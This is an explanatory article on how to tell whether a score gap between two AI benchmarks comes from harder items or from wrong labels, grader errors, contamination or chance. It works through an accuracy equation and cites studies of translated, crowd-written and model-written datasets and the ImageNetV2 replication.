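# Dataset Difficulty and Label Quality: How to Explain a Score Gap Between Two Benchmarks

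## What a difference in score between two datasets can mean

Researchers and companies test AI models on datasets, also called benchmarks. Each *item* in a dataset is a question, image or task together with its *label*, the answer that the dataset's makers recorded as correct. A model attempts every item, and a grading procedure compares each attempt with the label. The model's *accuracy*, or score, is the share of attempts that pass.

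A model can score very differently on two datasets that test the same kind of task. Suppose it scores 90% on one set of school arithmetic questions and 75% on another. The second set may hold harder questions. It may also hold more questions whose recorded answers are wrong, so that the model loses marks for correct answers. Both kinds of item look the same in the results. Guo (2026) makes this point in *Hard or Mislabeled?* about *failure screens*, which are selection rules that keep only the items that chosen models get wrong. Difficulty and label quality both depend heavily on a dataset's *origin*, meaning who wrote or collected the items, from what source, and how they selected and labelled them.

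The same doubt arises within a single dataset when progress slows. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asks whether the remaining failures come from the models or from the dataset.

The cause of a score gap matters because people use scores to judge what models can do, and faulty items can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. OpenAI bases deployment and safety decisions partly on such scores, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

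### Difficulty for whom

*Apparent difficulty* is models' error rate on a dataset as scored, whatever the cause of the errors. If a model scores 75%, the dataset's apparent difficulty for that model is 25%. *Intrinsic difficulty* is the error rate of a stated group of solvers on only the well-posed, correctly labelled items. The group has to be stated because the same question can be easy for some solvers and hard for others. Nearly every adult with pen and paper can work out 17 × 24, for example, but hardly any seven-year-old can.

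*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) proposes a measure of how hard a dataset is for a given family of models. It counts, in bits, how much better those models predict the labels when they see the input than when they do not. The fewer the bits, the harder the dataset is for that family. In the paper's example, if we encrypted sentences labelled as positive or negative, the text would still contain all its original information, but a model trained on ordinary English could no longer use it.

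Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much usable information SNLI and MultiNLI hold for BERT, an early language model. Both datasets test whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI held significantly more usable information, which fits with MultiNLI drawing on a wider range of genres. But the measure is calculated from the recorded labels, so a wrong label lowers it just as a hard sentence does. Some of the items it rated hardest in SNLI, and in a dataset of grammaticality judgements called CoLA, were mislabelled. For example, the sentence "Cynthia chewed" is among the hardest in CoLA and is labelled "ungrammatical".

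A score also depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the score as an average over the n items,

S = (1/n) · [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)],

where zᵢ is the difficulty of item i and s(z) is the model's expected success at difficulty z. Take a model that solves 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. On a dataset that is four-fifths easy it scores about 90%. On a dataset that is two-fifths easy it scores about 75%. Every label in both may be right, and the easy items in one may be no easier than those in the other.

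A dataset can also be difficult in ways its makers did not intend. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists this among the common faults of test items, alongside wrong answer keys and bad grading. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require answers in a structured format, which can be hard for a model to produce. If an arithmetic item requires such a format, a model that can add may still fail it. The item is well posed and its label is right, so the failure counts towards intrinsic difficulty, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability at arithmetic.

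### Causes other than difficulty

A *label error* is a wrong label on a well-posed item. For example, the question "How many minutes are there in three and a half hours?" might have the label 180. The answer is 210, so every solver who gives it is marked wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers judged each flagged item that went to review. The estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. Differences of that size can produce a score gap of several points between two datasets of equal difficulty.

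An *ambiguous item* has several defensible answers, or too little information to determine one. For example, the answer to "Sam arrives at eight and leaves at six. How long does he stay?" could be ten hours or twenty-two. Changing the label doesn't fix such a question. When Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned fifteen older datasets for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they corrected the label if only the label was wrong, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory question, from a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. In their sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the label of only one, so checking the answer key alone would have missed nearly all of the faults. *Label quality* is the share of a dataset's items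 that are both well posed and correctly labelled.

A *grader error* occurs when the grading program misjudges an answer even though the label is correct. For example, if the label is 0.5 and the model answers "1/2", a program that accepts only an exact match of characters marks the correct answer wrong. About 81% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed use exact matching for at least part of the score. In programming datasets, the grader is usually a set of automated tests. OpenAI found that the tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The opposite error occurs when tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes.

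*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. For example, the training data might include a quiz site's page with an arithmetic question and its answer. The model could then answer that question correctly but fail when someone changes the numbers. Contamination usually raises a score, so a model can score higher on a dataset that has circulated for years than on a new one, even if the items are equally hard for a solver who has seen neither. When OpenAI probed several leading models, every one could reproduce either the human-written fix or exact details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

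Chance alone can also produce a gap. If two tests of 100 questions are drawn at random from the same 2,000, a model may score 88% on one and 93% on the other because of *sampling error*. Bean and colleagues describe the items of any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. For a random sample of n items, the standard error of a score A is √(A(1 − A)/n). At 90% and 100 items, this is 3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 4, so a gap of 5 points is unremarkable. But with 1,000 items in each dataset, the standard error of a gap between 90% and 75% is about 1.7 points, so luck in the choice of items cannot plausibly explain it. A smaller source of random variation is the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or sampling run. Rerunning the same model recipe with a different seed usually gives a slightly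 different score. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### The accuracy equation

To see how wrong labels and difficulty combine, divide a dataset into the items with correct labels and the items with wrong ones. Let e be the share of wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and r the rate at which the model's answer matches a wrong label. The observed accuracy A is then

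A = (1 − e)a + e·r.

The term (1 − e)a holds the marks that the model earns by being right. The term e·r holds the marks that it earns by giving the same wrong answer as the label. Rearranged, the equation yields the quantity that people usually want to know:

a = (A − e·r)/(1 − e).

If every item is well posed and the grader makes no mistakes, 1 − a is the intrinsic difficulty of the dataset for that model, and 1 − A is the apparent difficulty. The same scheme covers ambiguous items and grader errors if e stands for all faulty items and r for the rate at which the model happens to be marked correct on them. When an item has two defensible answers, r may well be closer to a half than to zero.

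In an invented example, a model scores 90% on dataset X and 75% on dataset Y. Checks of X have found that 1% of its labels are wrong. In each dataset, the model's answer matches the label on 5% of the wrongly labeled items. Nobody has checked the labels of Y.

| Dataset | Observed accuracy A | Share of wrong labels e | Match rate r | Accuracy on correct labels a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 1% | 5% | 90.9% |
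| Y, if many labels are wrong | 75% | 18% | 5% | 90.4% |
| Y, if few labels are wrong | 75% | 1% | 5% | 75.7% |

If 18% of Y's labels are wrong, then 820 of every 1,000 items have correct labels and 180 have wrong ones. The model's answers match 741 of the correct labels and 9 of the wrong ones, for a score of 75%. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled items is therefore about 90%, half a point below its figure for X, so label errors explain almost the whole gap and Y is hardly any harder than X. If only 1% of Y's labels are wrong, the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items is about 76%, and difficulty explains the gap. If 10% are wrong, that accuracy is about 83%, and label errors and difficulty each explain part of the gap.

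All of these accounts are consistent with scores of 90% and 75%, so the scores alone cannot identify the cause. They do limit the share of Y's labels that can be wrong. Since a cannot exceed 100%, a score of 75% with r at 5% means that at most about 26% of the labels are wrong, and any share up to that limit is possible. Testing more models on Y does not help on its own, because each model adds one score but also two unknowns, its own a and r. Telling the accounts apart requires information other than scores, such as an audit of a sample of Y's labels.

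### Why the match rate matters

It is tempting to treat every wrong label as a lost mark, which amounts to setting r to zero. A little algebra shows when that goes wrong. Subtracting a from both sides of the accuracy equation leaves

A − a = e(r − a).

Wrong labels pull the score below a, the model's accuracy on correctly labeled items, only when r, the rate at which the model matches wrong labels, is lower than a. If r equals a, they don't change the score, and if r is higher, they raise it. Suppose again that 18% of Y's labels are wrong and the score is 75%, but the model matches half of the wrong labels instead of 5%. Its accuracy on the correctly labeled items is then about 80%. If it matches 90% of the wrong labels, that accuracy is only about 72%. With 18% wrong labels, the score could therefore be well below the model's accuracy on correctly labeled items or above it, depending on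 r.

A model matches wrong labels more often when it makes the same mistakes as the labellers. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) describes label noise with a table giving the probability that an item of true class i carries the label j, for each pair of classes. Suppose that labellers call one husky in ten a malamute, and that a model answers "malamute" for three huskies in ten. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label on 30% of the mislabelled huskies. It matches on more if the same blurred photographs mislead both. A model trained on labels from the same labellers may also learn to make the same mistake. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors and the labeller's are not independent.

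A perfect solver answers every good item correctly and never repeats a wrong label, so a = 1, r = 0, and its score is 1 − e. With 18% wrong labels, it scores 82%. *TamilEOT* (2026) calculates this ceiling for a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, where the task is to judge whether a speaker has finished a turn. From a check of 197 clips, it estimates that 97.1% of the labels are correct, so a model that scored well above that would be repeating the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13%, so wrong labels were not what limited its score, even allowing for the fact that the check was small and done by one listener.

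On some datasets, models already score above the ceiling. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong. A perfect solver would score about 89.5%, yet the audit considers a model that scores 98.8%. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, r must be at least 0.89, because even a model that matched every correct label would need more than nine points from the mislabeled items. The audit also found near-duplicates of about 35% of the test pages in the training data, so part of the score may come from memorized training pages.

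OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later programming benchmark, are broken. Leading models have reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that check too little and accept both correct and incomplete solutions. The highest score a perfect solver can get is therefore somewhat above 70%, and a model can pass a broken task without repeating anyone's error.

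The match rate also differs between models, which can distort rankings. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet items whose labels their reviewers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The method may have helped ResNet-18, because the algorithm that flagged the errors and suggested the corrections used predictions from ResNet-50, a closely related network. The rankings on the whole dataset barely changed, because the corrected items made up only about 3% of it.

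Land and Bikel (2026) report an extreme case in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. One reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. On a dataset with 5% wrong labels, that difference alone would add two points to the model's accuracy relative to its peers. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or tuning to the benchmark, but they cannot determine which from the response data.

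Match rates can also be very low. In *word sense disambiguation*, the task is to pick the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a *relabelling* of a standard dataset that changed the labels of 211 items. In general, relabelling means having people judge the correct answers again, independently of the original labels. On the 211 items, GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5, so it had matched the old label on between 2% and 10% of them. This is also evidence against its having memorised the published answers. The figure probably understates r for wrong labels in general, because a panel of models selected the items for human review, choosing those where the models' answers most strongly contradicted the label. Wrong labels that matched the models' answers were therefore the least likely to be reviewed.

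## How the way a dataset was made changes its score

The way a dataset was made affects its score by changing both its intrinsic difficulty and its label quality. For example, simple questions written with care make an easy dataset with good labels, while a bad translation of a hard exam makes a hard dataset with poor labels. The main sources are crowd work, expert writing, past exams, translation and language models, and many datasets combine several.

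### Crowd workers

Paid crowd workers wrote much of SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, each worker saw a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences about it, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. Each hypothesis was labeled according to the instruction the worker was following when writing it.

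Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that these sentences often reveal the label. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while always guessing the most common label gets about 35%. The workers tended to write each type of sentence in the same few ways. To contradict a caption, many used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective such as "tall". For one that was certainly true, they made the caption vaguer, for example by changing a dog to an animal. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

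Clues in the wording can make a dataset look easy even if every label is right. The sentence "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, but a model can label it correctly from the word "not" alone.

Gururangan and colleagues called the items their classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard", then tested three stronger models that were also given the premises. The best, DIIN, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On the MultiNLI test set whose genres match the training data, it scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. Overall, DIIN scored 86.5% on SNLI and 77.0% on that MultiNLI test set, but easy items made up 67% of the first and only 54% of the second. With SNLI's proportion of easy items, DIIN would have scored about 80% on MultiNLI, so the difference in proportions accounts for roughly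 three points of the 9.5-point gap. The hard items may also include more label errors, since a classifier that relies on writers' habits will tend to fail when the label is wrong.

In 2018, Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets of this kind for the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that on six of them, a classifier that saw only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label. Such classifiers do poorly on the *Adversarial NLI* (2019) dataset, whose makers selected items that models got wrong.

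A clue in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it, though. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a classifier could label without the premise and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. Models trained on whole items still took the edited premise into account. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that models may rely on the clues, depending on the task and dataset. The 67% therefore shows what a model could score on SNLI without reading the premises, but it doesn't show how stronger models got their scores.

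Crowd workers' labels seem decent but not perfect. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, checked 300 SNLI items and agreed with 92.7% of the labels. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, screened workers before letting them write multiple-choice questions about short passages. Two other workers then answered each question. At least one of them chose the writer's answer for 90.3% of the questions, but both did so for only 65.7%.

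### Experts and examinations

Experts can write questions that few other people can answer, which raises intrinsic difficulty but also leaves fewer people able to check the labels. On tasks that look simple, expertise matters more for label quality. ScaLA-IS, for example, tests whether models can recognise ungrammatical Icelandic. Its makers used a program to delete a word or swap two neighbouring words in real sentences, then labelled the results incorrect. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the altered sentences are still grammatical. A linguist writing the items by hand would probably have avoided these labelling errors.

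Examiners can measure how hard each exam question is for people because real candidates have answered it. That difficulty carries over to models to some extent. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used questions from two American medical examinations, the USMLE and the PANCE, and found that signals from language models acting as candidates were associated with the difficulty measured on real candidates.

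Model estimates of difficulty are less reliable. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested how well ten models could estimate the difficulty of questions from ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. The models produced useful rankings but misjudged the overall level of difficulty, and they did worse on questions with diagrams or tables. Such estimates are weak evidence of which of two exam-derived datasets is harder.

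Examiners have good reason to get the answer key right, because candidates can contest a wrong one. But a benchmark's makers may change the exam's format, which can change the difficulty. In *Icelandic Math Eval*, a set of competition problems, models scored 6.7 points higher with multiple-choice options than without them. They also scored 17.5 points lower on problems that contain images. Past papers also often circulate online, so contamination is a risk.

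### Translated items

A good translation should leave a question about as hard as before for a solver equally fluent in both languages. But the makers of a translated dataset usually copy the original labels, including any errors. If the translation changes the meaning, a label that was right becomes wrong. For example, one English arithmetic problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but its German version asks how many are, so the copied label is wrong even though the German question is well posed.

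That example comes from MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K that professional translators put into ten languages. On the original files, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) traced nearly all of this gap to errors in the grading program and the questions, rather than to a weakness in French. For example, the grading program read "2.000", the French way of writing two thousand, as 2. Fixing such grader errors raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The final scores were 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French.

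Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 of the original English questions, mostly because they were ambiguous. Their method favours high scores because they looked for faults mainly in questions that most strong models had failed, and revised these until models could solve them. The faults they describe are real, but this procedure partly explains the scores near 100%.

Ingimundarson and colleagues measured how common faults are in Icelandic benchmarks. They randomly sampled a tenth of each of twelve datasets, up to 250 items per dataset. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated every sampled item. They marked an item "OK" if it was valid and "Flawed" if it had errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary. A third category covered items that were incorrect, severely flawed or clearly machine-translated. The table gives the results for seven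 of the datasets. EuroEval, a European leaderboard, and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, use different translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions.

| Dataset | How the Icelandic version was made | Items rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | Machine translation | 250 | None OK |
| MMLU-IS | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% OK |
| ARC, EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% OK, 37% severely flawed |
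| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with names adapted | 112 | 55% OK, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA-IS | Written by a language model, unchecked | 250 | Under half OK |
| IcelandicQA | Written by a language model, corrected by people | 200 | Much better than MultiWikiQA-IS, with some errors |
| WinoGrande-IS | Human translation | 109 | None severely flawed |

Machine-translated datasets can differ widely in quality even when the same model translated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, but the share of OK items is nearly three times as high in Miðeind's version as in EuroEval's. One question in EuroEval's version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version also has errors, such as a question that changes Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson.

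A dataset's description can also be misleading. The makers of Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, say that human experts translated it without machine help, but the Icelandic version had a rather low share of OK items. In one question about places, the option that should be the country Turkey is the Icelandic word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

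The raters knew which datasets were machine-made, which may have influenced their ratings. Their agreement was low for HellaSwag-IS, MMLU-IS and EuroEval's ARC, although for HellaSwag-IS they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The share of OK items is also not the same as label quality, because a question with a spelling mistake can still have one correct answer. If all the merely flawed items in EuroEval's ARC are usable, its label quality is about 63% rather than 20%.

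In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions that DeepL had machine-translated into 20 European languages. Language models marked the translation errors, and eight other models answered the questions in English and in translation. When a question contained a translation error, the models' chance of answering correctly was 6 to 8 points lower, after controlling for whether the model had solved the English original.

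GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in the question for 63% of the translated answers, but the total loss was only about 4 points, so most of these errors evidently did little harm. The share of flawed translations is therefore the wrong value for e, the share of faulty items in the accuracy equation. The estimate is also rough, because GPT-5.2 often disagreed with professional translators about where the errors were. The ranking of the eight models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the errors, so a translated dataset may rank models correctly while understating all their scores.

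### Items written by language models

A language model can write thousands of questions with little effort, but people still need to check them. In MultiWikiQA-IS, one question is which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The accompanying article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and doesn't mention a Sigurjón, and the labelled answer is her parents. IcelandicQA also began with model-written questions. GPT-4 wrote them from Wikipedia and news articles, as Arnardóttir, Einarsson and colleagues describe in *WikiQA-IS*, and people then verified and corrected them. This checking probably explains much of the difference in quality, although the two datasets also used different models and sources.

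Questions with checked labels can still be easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) measured validity and difficulty separately. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA asks what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP requires steps such as counting or subtraction. The researchers counted a question as valid if it followed the original guidelines. In small trials where the model received the instructions written for CondaQA's crowd workers, at most a quarter of its questions were valid. After many rounds of new prompts and automatic filters, one of the authors judged 72.8% of its CondaQA questions and 88.7% of its DROP questions valid.

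Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared human-written and model-written questions in random order. They rated the model-written questions valid slightly more often. For CondaQA, the rates were 64.5% for model-written questions and 58.1% for human-written ones, and for DROP they were 81.2% and 78.1%.

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid model-written questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. They tested five models on both versions. On DROP, all five scored between 17 and 24 points higher on the model-written questions. On CondaQA they scored between 0.4 and 14 points higher, but with only 59 model-written questions the standard error of a score is about 5 points, so most of those differences could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 was an exception on a stricter CondaQA measure, which requires correct answers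 to the same question for all four versions of a passage. It scored lower on the model-written version (36.4%) than on the original (51.2%). GPT-4o ranked last of the five on the human-written CondaQA questions and first on the model-written ones, though that may also be partly due to chance.

The model-written questions may be easier because they are simpler. Those for CondaQA averaged 18 words, against 27 for the human-written ones. The original DROP also included only questions that an earlier model could not answer, while the new version had no such filter. The human-written DROP sample seems to have been unusually hard as well. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on a thousand questions from the full DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the model-written questions. Only the model-written questions went through the new agreement check, so wrong or ambiguous labels may explain some of the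 lower scores on the originals.

Proebsting and Poliak kept more things constant by giving three language models SNLI's premises and nearly the same instructions that its crowd workers had received. GPT-4's labels were about as good as SNLI's, with 94.3% agreement in a sample of 300. Yet classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 often reused the same ways of contradicting a caption, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears over 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training items it wrote. A single model can repeat one pattern throughout a dataset, which is less likely when many people with different habits write the items.

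Asking a model for harder questions may not solve this. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested models on questions from a large reading and writing examination and found that all of them struggled to recognise the hard ones. GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than test-takers found them. A model that misjudges difficulty may write an easy question when asked for a hard one.

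### Why comparing existing datasets does not show the cause

Existing datasets with different origins usually differ in several other ways. Humans translated WinoGrande-IS and a machine translated HellaSwag-IS, but the two also come from different English datasets and test different skills. According to *The Icelandic WinoGrande dataset v. 1.0*, the translators also adjusted or skipped examples that were subjective or tied to a culture, and ended up with 1,095 from an original 1,767. The dataset's good ratings may be due as much to this selection as to the translation. Likewise, physics questions from past examinations may differ from those that experts wrote for a benchmark in topic, format and how they were checked, as well as in who wrote them. A score gap between two such datasets shows that origin and score are associated, but not which difference caused the gap.

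Sugawara and colleagues say an earlier comparison of reading tests has "fundamental confounding factors" because some of its questions came from experts, some from crowd workers and some from programs. For their own experiment, they took passages from seven sources, including children's stories, Wikipedia and graduate admission tests. Crowd workers received passages at random and wrote 620 questions for each source. The source made no significant difference to difficulty, which they measured as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models. The models averaged 72.3% on questions about the children's stories and 73.7% on questions about the admission-test passages. If an admission test's own questions are harder than the crowd workers' questions, difficult passages are probably not the main reason.

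The experiment also assigned workers at random to one of two sets of instructions. Asking them to write questions that would fool a model lowered the eight models' average score from 81.6% to 67.4%, and the share of valid questions from 92.0% to 88.7%. The change in instructions caused the lower scores here, and it affected label quality as well as difficulty.

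## Experiments that rebuild a test set by the same recipe

Existing datasets differ in too many ways for us to tell what causes a score gap between them. A rebuilt test set removes most of these differences. Researchers collect new items by following a well-known dataset's original procedure as closely as they can, then test the same models on both sets. If the procedures match, the new items should be about as hard and as well labelled as the old ones, and scores should hardly change.

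When scores do change, there are several possible reasons. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the change into three parts. In terms of accuracy A,

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)],

where S is the old test set and S′ the new one. D stands for the unlimited supply of items that the old procedure could have produced, and D′ for the supply from the new procedure.

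The first bracket is large if models do better on the particular items in the old test than on other items of the same kind. Contamination has this effect, as does *adaptive overfitting*, in which researchers spend years choosing whichever model designs score best on one test. The middle bracket covers systematic differences between the two procedures, such as harder items or more wrong labels. The last bracket is the effect of chance in sampling the new items. With 10,000 items, it rarely changes a score by more than a point.

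Nobody can test a model on D or D′ directly, so an experiment measures only the sum of the brackets. Difficulty and label quality also both contribute to the middle bracket, and separating their effects requires further evidence.

### ImageNetV2

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". Its makers gathered photographs for each class from image search engines, showed them to crowd workers, and kept those that a convincing majority said showed the class. Researchers usually report accuracy on a fixed set of 50,000 of these photographs.

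Recht and colleagues built a new set, ImageNetV2, with ten photographs for each class. They took candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original makers had, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 photographs and ticked those that showed the class. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. For the class "goldfish", a clear picture of a goldfish gets nearly 100%, while a picture of some other fish, or one in which the goldfish is hard to make out, gets less.

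The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for the old set and match the new one to it, class by class. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range. The researchers then checked the new set and removed wrongly labelled pictures, but missed some. The average selection frequency was 73% for the new set and 71% for the old one, so the new set seemed, if anything, slightly easier.

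Even so, every model scored lower on it, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Adaptive overfitting was the obvious suspect, because researchers had been tuning models on the same photographs for almost ten years. But later models have had more of this tuning, so they should have lost the most, and they did not. The new scores lie close to a straight line,

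new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point that a model had gained on the old set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could not exclude a kind of overfitting that costs every model about the same. Testing for that would probably require photographs from the original collection effort that nobody had used since.

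Wrong labels are also unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose the new photographs were no harder but an extra share e of them had wrong labels, and every model's predictions matched those labels at the same rate r. The new accuracy would be (1 − e) times the old accuracy plus e·r, a line with a slope below 1. If r is zero, e must be about 13% to bring the best model down to 72.2%. AlexNet would then score about 49%, five points above its actual score. Wrong labels could produce the observed line only if better models matched them much more often than weaker ones.

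A general rise in difficulty fits the scores better. In an illustrative model from Recht and colleagues, each photograph has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Averaged over all photographs, the accuracy is

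A = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

If μ rises and σ stays the same, Φ⁻¹(A) falls by the same amount for every classifier. It fell by 0.36 for the best model, from 0.95 to 0.59, and by 0.31 for AlexNet, from 0.16 to −0.15.

The most direct evidence for difficulty came from two more test sets, which Recht and colleagues made from the same candidates with stricter selection rules.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
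|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets used the same source, workers and manual check for wrong labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the ImageNetV2 photographs were slightly harder for models than the originals. In a similar rebuild of CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, models lost 3 to 15 points, but people did about equally well on the old and new images that models found hardest.

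This left a puzzle. Selection frequency strongly affects accuracy, and the researchers had matched it, so the new photographs should not have been harder.

### Why matching on a noisy measurement fails

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a photograph's true selection frequency, the share of all workers who would tick it. A photograph that 70% would tick could easily get five ticks out of ten, or nine. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but the errors do not cancel out when researchers use the estimates to choose photographs.

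Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B whose results match those in pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads all ten times and gets picked. Its recorded flips are identical to a rigged coin's, so the mistake can be found only by flipping it again, and in ten more flips it will land heads about five times.

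The Flickr candidates were like pile B because they included many unclear or irrelevant pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A Flickr picture with a high estimate was therefore more likely to have been overestimated by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same estimate.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let the true selection frequency s follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original dataset. Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α + β), so the original dataset has the higher average. If n workers judge each picture and researchers match on the results, the true selection frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

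n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β).

With α = β = 2 and n = 10, the new set is a mixture with weight 10/14 on the intended distribution and 4/14 on the unfiltered pool, as though nobody had screened 29% of its pictures. The intended distribution averages 60% and the pool averages 50%, so the new set averages about 57%.

The new set includes a share of the unfiltered pool because the researchers choose pictures by their ticks, not by s. To reproduce the original distribution, they would need to accept each picture with a probability proportional to s. In this example, matching on ten workers' ticks makes the probability proportional to 10s + 2. Pictures that only 10% of workers would tick end up more than twice as common as they should be, and pictures that 90% would tick end up about 13% less common than they should be. Using more workers reduces the pool's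 share but never removes it. With 40 workers, the pool still makes up 4/44 of the new set, or 9%.

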